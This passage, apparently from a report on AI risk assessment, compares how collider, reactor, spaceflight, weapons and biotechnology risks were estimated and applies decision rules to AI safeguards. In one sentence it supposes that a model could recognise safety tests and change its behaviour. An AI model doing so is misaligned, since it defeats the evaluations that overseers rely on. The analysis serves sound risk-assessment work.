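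The result depends on which lunar collisions count as similar enough. The number of collisions in the table accounts for the many strangelets that would break apart in the lunar soil before doing any damage.

| Lunar collisions counted | Effective number | Upper limit on RHIC's ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold or similar with iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
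| Iron with iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar with iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

The collisions most like RHIC's give no reassurance. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a good enough substitute for gold. The choice of reference class changes the answer here by a factor of 50 billion.

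Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed another gap. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest on the Moon would probably fly off fast and break apart. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so they might leave a strangelet almost at rest and intact. Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits RHIC's risk to at most about 2 in 100 million over ten years.

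This argument had a gap too. If strangelets lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than millions of years, those formed in space would decay before they reached a star, but one formed at RHIC could still have time to start absorbing matter. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They relied mainly on theory, including a model of how particles clump together, under which the chance that RHIC would make a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 in 10³⁵.

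### Kent's objection to "safe"

Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit on the risk made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent objected that the limit was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth during that time. If the risk equalled the limit, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet over the whole period, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

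Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar mistake in the first version of their review, which described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the reason. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have created some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules that out overwhelmingly. But if the risk were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

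After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

A 2 in 100 million chance of killing all six billion people then alive corresponds to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that this limit alone wasn't good enough, because nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applied to the world's population, the same standard would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵, even without counting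 future generations. According to *New Scientist*, De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people alive.

Kent's calculation doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, because an upper limit is the highest risk the evidence allows, and the true risk could be zero. Kent accepted this and did not address whether theory alone showed the experiment was safe. The dispute was about what the limits could establish without that theory. Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the assessment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had also suggested appointing a separate team to look for flaws in the case for safety.

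The more general point in that earlier paper is that nobody can be more confident in any limit than in the assumptions behind it. A claim that the risk is below 2 in a million is convincing only if the chance that a crucial assumption is wrong is comparably small.

### A probability that depends on a sound argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that an expert's argument is sound. When the expert calculates a probability, the result is P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X):

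P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

This is the two-term formula used earlier for AI hazards, except that it depends on whether an argument is sound rather than whether a capability emerges. Suppose a report gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were zero, the total would still be one in a million.

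Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right. Dar and colleagues needed around 30 steps to derive their limit, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

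The flaw may be in the calculation, the model, or the underlying theory. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo shows how a model can fail even when the scientists understand the theory. Their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The collider argument contained a flaw as well. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can exist only on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, all remaining observers would still find that their own planet had survived. After correcting for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

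### Whether the formula proves too much

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a possible flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report's figure. But when that figure is one in a billion, the risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, so almost any other value raises the total.

Another worry is that no argument is ever certain, so no amount of work could make a risk acceptable. One answer is to use several independent arguments, so that if one fails, another may still hold. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, the black holes should still be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones long ago. If that were wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed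 certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If the arguments share an assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three fail is at least one in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that, say, dropping a pencil won't end the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

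The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest value to justify. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

A flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions that would defeat the cosmic-ray limits would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Bethe could have said much the same about an arithmetical error in LA-602. Under the formula, anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion also has to explain why a disaster would be unlikely even if the main argument failed, but this doesn't show that the collider risk was really one in a million.

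Ord and colleagues did not think physicists had done this for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had good grounds for an estimate that low, and called for further work by a group that included experts from outside physics.

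### What AI assessors lack

Physical theory gave these assessors limits that AI assessors don't have. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew the most energy a nitrogen reaction could contribute, so they could choose the worst value for each uncertain quantity and still find that the fire would go out. No known law sets a comparable limit on what the next AI model will be able to do, or on how many people will misuse it. In the running example, the worst values gave a three-year risk of 22%. An assessor can use that figure to justify precautions, but not to dismiss the hazard.

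Collider physicists could also point to a great many collisions that had already happened in nature, though these natural trials were imperfect. For an AI capability that no model has had, the closest substitutes are tests of related abilities and of weaker models. It is much less clear how to extrapolate from those tests than from one particle collision to another.

The flawed-argument formula makes little difference when the estimate is high. Suppose an assessor estimates the risk of an AI hazard at 3%, with a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and a 10% risk if it is. The overall estimate rises only to 3.7%. The formula matters much more for low estimates, as in the earlier example where a 10% chance that an argument was wrong raised an estimate of 0.01% to about 0.2%. A rating of "remote" therefore needs a much stronger argument than a rating of "possible".

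Developers can combine several arguments, as the LHC physicists did. They might argue that a model lacks the capability to cause harm, that it has no propensity to do so, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. If one argument failed, the others could still hold. But much of the evidence for all three comes from tests of the same model, so a model that recognises those tests and changes its behaviour could undermine all three at once.

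## Historical judgments: reactors, spacecraft and biotechnology

People could not have learned from experience that physicists had underestimated the atmosphere or collider risks, because nobody would have survived the disaster. Other assessors have estimated the probability of unprecedented but survivable disasters, and later events have tested some of those estimates.

### A reactor meltdown at 1 in 20,000

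By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. On its own, that record shows only that the yearly risk per reactor was probably below about 1.5%. The US government wanted a better estimate and paid for a three-year study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The result, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is better known as WASH-1400. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

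Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure down to individual pumps, valves and human errors. RepliBench later adapted this method. The team found rates for these failures and errors and combined them to estimate one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They thought the true rate might be up to five times higher or lower, between one per 4,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years.

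The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an earlier estimate, from a 1957 poll of experts, that put the yearly chance of a major reactor accident at around one in a million. A major accident in this sense was more severe than a core melt alone, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The government admitted at the time that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

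Critics attacked WASH-1400, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small.

Lewis and colleagues found problems in the individual estimates, in how the study combined them and in what it left out. Some failure rates rested on a handful of data points. The study team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team had claimed, and some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

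The worst problem in combining the probabilities was how to treat failures with a common cause. Suppose a control rod, which helps to shut the reactor down, fails one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods will all fail one time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures take the other two rods with them, all three will fail one time in a million. Rasmussen's team didn't know which model was right, so they took the geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", and recommended giving bounds when the data can't support a single number.

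Other errors made the estimate too high. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the results were at most four times too low and probably too high.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity got out.

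American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5% if WASH-1400's figure was right, and 22% if the true rate was ten times higher. After the accident, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should have been about 90% confident in the higher one. That is a large change, but it doesn't refute the study. American reactors have since passed 4,000 reactor-years without a second core melt, which puts the observed rate near the upper end of the study's range. Operators also made many changes after the accident, so the later record partly reflects safer reactors.

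WASH-1400 was better at predicting how accidents would happen. It had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and all three played a part at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. WASH-1400 had also predicted that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody outside the plant.

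The public mostly saw the study's summary, which compared the risk of 1,000 deaths from 100 reactors with the risk from a meteorite. The NRC concedes in its own historical account, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), that the summary presented its low probabilities with more assurance than the calculations justified. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami cut off their power. The Lewis panel had worried about this kind of common cause from outside the plant.

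### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

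A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, which provided a reference class. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

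Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100.

Managers also misread the flight record of the booster rockets' rubber seals, whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Hot gas had eroded the seals on several flights, once to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

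NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. Under the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. The first loss alone was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. A single outcome can therefore almost refute an estimate if the estimate is extreme and someone has offered a reasonable alternative.

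The engineers' estimate was also inexact. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used three decades of experience to recalculate the shuttle's risk at different stages. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes. In all, it fell by almost a factor of ten, so if the last flights had a risk near 1 in 100, the first had a risk near 1 in 10. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said in an interview reposted by the space-history site collectSPACE that there had been "no way to know at the time". That is fair for the foam that struck *Columbia*'s wing, which does not appear in the rocket failure record, but it is a poor defence of the 1 in 100,000 estimate, which that record already contradicted.

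### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 132 experts on weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. Newspapers and scholars have often repeated one result, that the experts saw a 50% chance of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within five years. CBS News presented it as the experts' conclusion, and Righetti describes it similarly. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected later citations, including a thesis that also used the figure.

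In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the experts answered separate questions about four kinds of attack anywhere in the world, and nobody asked them that question.

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 10% | 19.7% | 20% |
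| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 15% | 20.1% | 15% |
| Radiological attack by terrorists, affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% |

Lugar's report noted that the four risks were not independent and so could not simply be compounded, but it suggested that the total was "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. If the risks were independent, the five-year medians would give a total of 48% and the averages 61%. Using the medians, the total could be as low as 25%, if the other attacks happened only when a radiological one did, or as high as 60%, if no two kinds of attack happened in the same period.

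The exact wording also affects what counts as a correct forecast. No nuclear or radiological attack of the kind described took place in the following ten years. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq attacked with chlorine and explosives, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, so it is debatable whether these were major chemical attacks. In 2013, a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. United States intelligence attributed it to the Syrian government, so it would count as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction but not under Lugar's question, which was about terrorists.

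Even if none of the attacks happened, that doesn't refute a 50% forecast, which gave that outcome an even chance. The record clearly refutes only the answers of the four people who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years. But there is some reason to suspect that the whole group was too pessimistic. Michael Krepon, one of the respondents, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that the worst cases had not happened so far. He quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought that the people interested in this question tend to be those already inclined to worry about it. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, a congressional commission similarly predicted in December 2008 that terrorists would use a biological or nuclear weapon somewhere within five years. No mass-casualty attack of either kind followed.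 The two forecasts covered overlapping years and came from the same field, so they are not independent misses. Governments may also have prevented some attacks because they took such warnings seriously.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that organisms carrying the combined DNA might spread disease, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

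The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA had no accidents to count, and they sorted experiments by conjectured hazard, from minimal to high, without estimating probabilities. They matched each class with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and wanted researchers to postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into detailed rules for the research it funded.

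Evidence soon showed that the standard laboratory bacteria survived poorly in people. Researchers also tested one of the feared combinations under strict containment and found it far less infectious than the natural virus it came from. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, and no epidemic followed.

The scientists at Asilomar probably overestimated the danger of many experiments, most likely because they misjudged the individual hazards. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and had signed the 1974 appeal, soon came to see the restrictions as a mistake. But the classes were provisional, and researchers could test a feared organism on a small scale without releasing it. The scheme worked much like today's AI capability thresholds, but regulators mostly relaxed their rules because new experiments had made the hazards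 look smaller, while AI developers have sometimes revised a threshold because they could no longer test for it reliably.

### Laboratory escapes

A later dispute concerned research that makes flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that such a virus would escape and cause a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections of staff in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a roughly 5 to 60% chance that one infection would spread out of control, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did the work.

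The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran one of these laboratories in Rotterdam, replied in 2015. He also started from past infections, but lowered his estimate of the risk to account for each of his laboratory's extra protections, such as specialised equipment, vaccinated staff and plans for quarantine. He concluded that an escape of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years, at least three million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply. Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity analyst, objected that this estimate was far too low. Righetti cites Fouchier and Klotz as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions from similar models.

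The disagreement is largely about how to combine separate probabilities, as it was with the control rods. Six protections that each cut the risk tenfold will cut it a millionfold if they fail independently. If 1% of infections come from a lapse that defeats all six at once, such as a worker who doesn't notice or report an exposure, the protections together cut the risk only about a hundredfold. One in 33 billion is also far smaller than any plausible chance that the argument behind it is mistaken.

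Experience won't settle this disagreement soon, because both sides would expect a clean record. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, each with a 0.1% risk per year of causing a pandemic, there would still be a 90% chance that no pandemic resulted.

### Which cases people remember

These cases are not a random sample, because hardly anyone writes about a sensible estimate that was followed by an uneventful decade. People still discuss WASH-1400 partly because a reactor melted soon afterwards, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 partly because *Challenger* exploded. People remember the Lugar survey because its headline was alarming and the attacks didn't happen.

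This kind of selection can make accurate assessors seem biased. Suppose assessors correctly give a 1% chance to each of 200 independent disasters. About two will happen. A historian who studies only the disasters that happened will find that the assessors rated each one very unlikely, and may conclude that experts always underestimate risk. Another historian, who collects only famous warnings of disasters that never happened, will conclude the opposite. The cases here therefore can't show how often assessors are wrong, or in which direction.

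These historical cases are better evidence about how estimates go wrong, because a critic can find a faulty step without waiting for the outcome. The Lewis panel identified the weak treatment of common-cause failures before Three Mile Island, and its criticism would have been just as sound if no reactor had ever melted down.

Near misses also provide a larger and less selective sample than disasters do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains how analysts use a risk model to assess near misses. If inspectors find that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero and calculate how much the risk of core damage rose. NASA could have used eroded seals in the same way if managers had treated them as partial failures.

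### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a recent case whose outcome is still unknown, so hindsight can't have influenced the choice to include it. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and no one has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because few natural predators could consume them. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away, but they still recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. Some of them had hoped to do such work.

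The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria offered no probability of catastrophe. Their argument depends on several biological claims that other scientists can check, and they invited further scrutiny. Their estimate of the timing is a rough judgement, but their recommendation doesn't depend much on whether the true figure is ten years or thirty. Restraint would also disrupt little at this stage, since no industry or patient yet relies on mirror bacteria. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

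The scientists could name the project that would create the hazard, and a laboratory is very unlikely to build a mirror bacterium while trying to make something else. AI developers train models for general ability, and a dangerous capability may emerge along with many useful ones. Similar restraint in AI could therefore mean giving up far more than one line of research.

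## What each method recommends for the same hazard

Safeguards against AI hazards often cost more than not making mirror bacteria, and whether to pay for a safeguard can depend on which method the assessor uses.

Suppose the disaster in the running example would do 1,000 units of damage and a safeguard costs 30 units (both figures are invented). Once it is working, the safeguard removes 80% of the remaining risk. Buying it now saves an expected 800 units multiplied by the chance of the disaster, so it is worth buying only if the three-year risk is above 30/800, or 3.75%.

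At the point estimate of 2.8%, the recommendation is not to buy, because doing nothing has an expected cost of about 28 units, while buying now costs 30 plus a fifth of 28, or about 36. An assessor who wants a single number could instead average the nine estimates in the earlier table. The three ways of averaging them gave 4.3%, 5.4% and 6.8%, and at each of these buying has the lower expected cost.

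The range of 0.7% to 22%, which came from uncertainty about both arrival and harm, includes 3.75%. So an assessor who reports the range needs another rule for choosing.

### Rules for choosing with a range

Gamma-maximin is a cautious rule under which the assessor finds each option's worst expected result across the range of probabilities, then picks the option whose worst result is best. Here, both options do worst at 22%, where the expected loss is 219 units for doing nothing and 74 for buying, so gamma-maximin recommends buying.

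In this example, the rule gives the same answer as using the top of the range as a best guess. The bottom makes no difference, so an assessor with a range of 0.7% to 4% would also buy. Gamma-maximax, the optimistic counterpart, compares the best expected results. It recommends doing nothing, because the lowest expected cost of doing nothing is 7 units, compared with 31 for buying.

E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is best if the risk is 2%, and buying is best if it is 10%, so the assessor may do either. If new evidence narrowed the range to 1–3%, only doing nothing would remain permissible.

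Troffaes (2007) shows how the rules can conflict in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. A coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and a player must choose one of six bets. Gamma-maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. No probability in the range makes that bet the best of the six, so E-admissibility rules it out. The player could do better by choosing at random between two other bets, with a 20% chance of the one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and an 80% chance of the one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The average payout would be 2.4 whichever way the coin landed.

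Troffaes doesn't name a single correct rule. Gamma-maximin suits someone who cares only about the most pessimistic reasonable view, but it usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. E-admissibility leaves fewer options open as the evidence improves, so it better indicates whether the evidence settles the matter.

### Elga's objection

Elga objects that permissive rules such as E-admissibility can let someone pass up a sure gain. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a capability emerges this year between 10% and 80%. Someone offers the assessor two bets, one straight after the other:

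- Bet A loses $10 if the capability emerges and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the capability emerges and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, because bet A is favourable below 60% and bet B is favourable above 40%. With the range, each bet is favourable at some probabilities and unfavourable at others, so E-admissibility permits the assessor to refuse bet A and then bet B, even though accepting both would have been better whatever happened.

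The same weakness could waste a safety budget. Suppose the developer pays for the safeguard in two instalments of 15 units and gets no protection until it has paid both. E-admissibility permits the first payment. The second is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 1.9%, which is also inside the range, so the rule permits the developer to stop after spending 15 units and getting no protection.

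Gamma-maximin avoids this problem if the assessor thinks ahead, as *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) concedes. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the steps. If the assessor has already taken bet A, adding bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it could mean an expected loss of $5. If the assessor has refused bet A, taking bet B alone could mean an expected loss of $7.50, so the assessor would refuse that too. When deciding on bet A, the assessor is therefore choosing between both bets and neither, and gamma-maximin recommends both.

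In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that this works for any range if the assessor is certain that they will follow the rule later and won't change their beliefs in between. E-admissibility fails even with those assumptions. Mahtani replies that people with ranges bet inconsistently from one occasion to the next, which undermines the assumption that they can predict their own choices.

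*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends the permissive rules instead, arguing that someone with a range of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets.

Organisations can also remedy this in practice by deciding on related purchases together and signing a contract for the whole sequence. Elga rejects a similar proposal for individuals because someone who cares only about money has no reason to follow a plan for its own sake, but a contract gives a developer a reason to follow the plan.

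Gamma-maximin has a different flaw. As Elga notes in the erratum, it can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. The earlier test of unknown reliability widened an assessor's estimate that a model had a capability from exactly 10% to between 1.2% and 50%, whatever the result. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 units and would prevent a loss of 200 if the model has the capability. Without the test, the expected loss is 20, so the assessor doesn't buy the safeguard. After the test, the worst expected loss is 100, so the assessor buys it. An assessor who foresees this would pay up to 10 units (30 minus 20) not to see a free test result. A developer that adopted gamma-maximin would therefore need a separate obligation to run tests.

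### Buying when the capability appears

The assessor can also wait and buy the safeguard only if the capability appears, which is a simple version of the if-then commitments that developers have made. Suppose the developer detects the capability at once and the safeguard works immediately. If the capability arrives in the first year, the developer pays 30 units for the safeguard and faces about 12 more in expected damage, for a total of about 42. The total is about 40 if it arrives in the second year and 38 if it arrives in the third. There is a 42% chance that it doesn't arrive, in which case the total is just the 6 units of damage expected without AI. The average of these totals, weighted by probability, is about 26 units, which is less than the total for either doing nothing or buying now.

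The advantage disappears if the safeguard takes a year to install. The developer still pays for it but has no protection in the first year after the capability arrives, so the expected cost rises to about 35. That includes the cost of safeguards ordered in the third year, which would start working only after the period ends. Without them, the expected cost is about 31, still more than the expected cost of doing nothing.

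The table gives the expected cost of each policy under the best guess and at the two ends of the range.

| Policy | Lowest risk (0.7%) | Best guess (2.8%) | Highest risk (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7 | 28 | 219 |
| Buy now, works at once | 31 | 36 | 74 |
| Buy on arrival, works at once | 10 | 26 | 73 |
| Buy now, works after a year | 33 | 41 | 122 |
| Buy on arrival, works after a year | 11 | 35 | 148 |

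If the safeguard works at once, buying on arrival costs less than buying now in all three columns, though only slightly less at the highest risk. If the safeguard takes a year to install, the costs of the two policies differ much more at the highest risk, and gamma-maximin recommends buying now. Installation time can therefore change the recommendation even when the assessor's beliefs about AI stay the same.

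Under the best guess, buying on arrival is cheaper than doing nothing only if the developer detects the capability and has the safeguard working within a little over three months of the capability's arrival. A safeguard that takes a day to switch on is little help if the developer's tests take a year to detect the capability.

A developer can avoid the gap by holding the model back until the safeguard is ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to stop deployment and to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards do. In the example, releasing the model without protection for a year would add 18 units of expected damage, because the chance of harm rises from 0.2% to 2%. Holding it back is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. This assumes that nobody steals the model and that no competitor releases a similar one.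 Holding the model back also does little against autonomous replication, which doesn't require a release.

### What a scenario planner would ask

A scenario planner would ask which precautions help in most futures and which choices the developer could reverse later. The planner would not try to decide which column of the table is right.

The developer could also prepare the safeguard without installing it. Suppose that for 5 units the developer can draw up plans, reserve equipment and train staff, so that a safeguard that would have taken a year to install works as soon as it is bought. Preparing now and buying when the capability arrives then costs 15 units at the lowest risk, 31 under the best guess and 78 at the highest risk. Among the policies available when installation takes a year, preparing is the cheapest at the highest risk and within about 8 units of the cheapest at the other two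 risk levels. Doing nothing costs 141 units more than preparing at the highest risk.

The planner needs less information to make this choice than an assessor would need to defend 2.8%, but still needs to know how long installation takes. Detailed scenarios can help planners estimate that. Carpenter and colleagues want each scenario to describe how people could limit the damage. Writing out those steps might show, for instance, that the safeguard depends on hardware with a ten-month waiting list, which a probability of arrival would not reveal.

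If a choice is reversible, the developer also doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. Suppose it can rent the safeguard for 10 units a year and cancel at any time. It then needs to estimate only the next year's risk, and should rent if that risk is above 1.25%. Under the best guess, the risk in the coming year is 0.65%, so the developer would wait. Once the capability arrived, the risk would be 2% and the developer would rent. If the safeguard works at once, this policy costs about 21 units over three years, compared with 26 for buying the safeguard when the capability arrives.

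Adopting a safeguard early can also commit a developer to the wrong one, because a safeguard designed before anyone has seen the capability may protect against the wrong use of it. Koessler and colleagues count avoiding premature safety measures among the arguments for setting limits on risk itself. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer that is unsure of the risk has a reason to prefer a reversible choice to an irreversible one, even if its best guess slightly favours the irreversible one.

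### What better information is worth

It may be better to pay for more research than for the safeguard. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to all nine combinations of arrival rate and harm rate in the earlier table. The average risk is then 5.4%, so the assessor would buy the safeguard now, at an expected cost of about 41 units. Someone who knew which combination was correct would buy the safeguard in only three of the nine cases and have an expected cost of about 30 units, so perfect information is worth about 11 units.

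Learning only the rate of harm after arrival would be worth 9.6 units, and learning only the rate of arrival would be worth 5.5, so research on harm again deserves more money than forecasts of arrival. These values depend on the equal weights, which the evidence doesn't justify, but estimating the value of research requires some weights.

The results also have to come soon enough. If the assessor put off the purchase for a year to wait for a perfect study, the lost protection would be worth about 9 units, which is most of the study's value. A study as slow as the laboratory trial with beginners is more useful if the developer prepares the safeguard while waiting for the results.

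Research is useful for this decision only if some plausible result would change it. If the safeguard cost 2 units instead of 30, buying it now would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.25%, which includes the whole range. An assessor could then decide to buy it without settling which method to use.

### Developers' actual lead times

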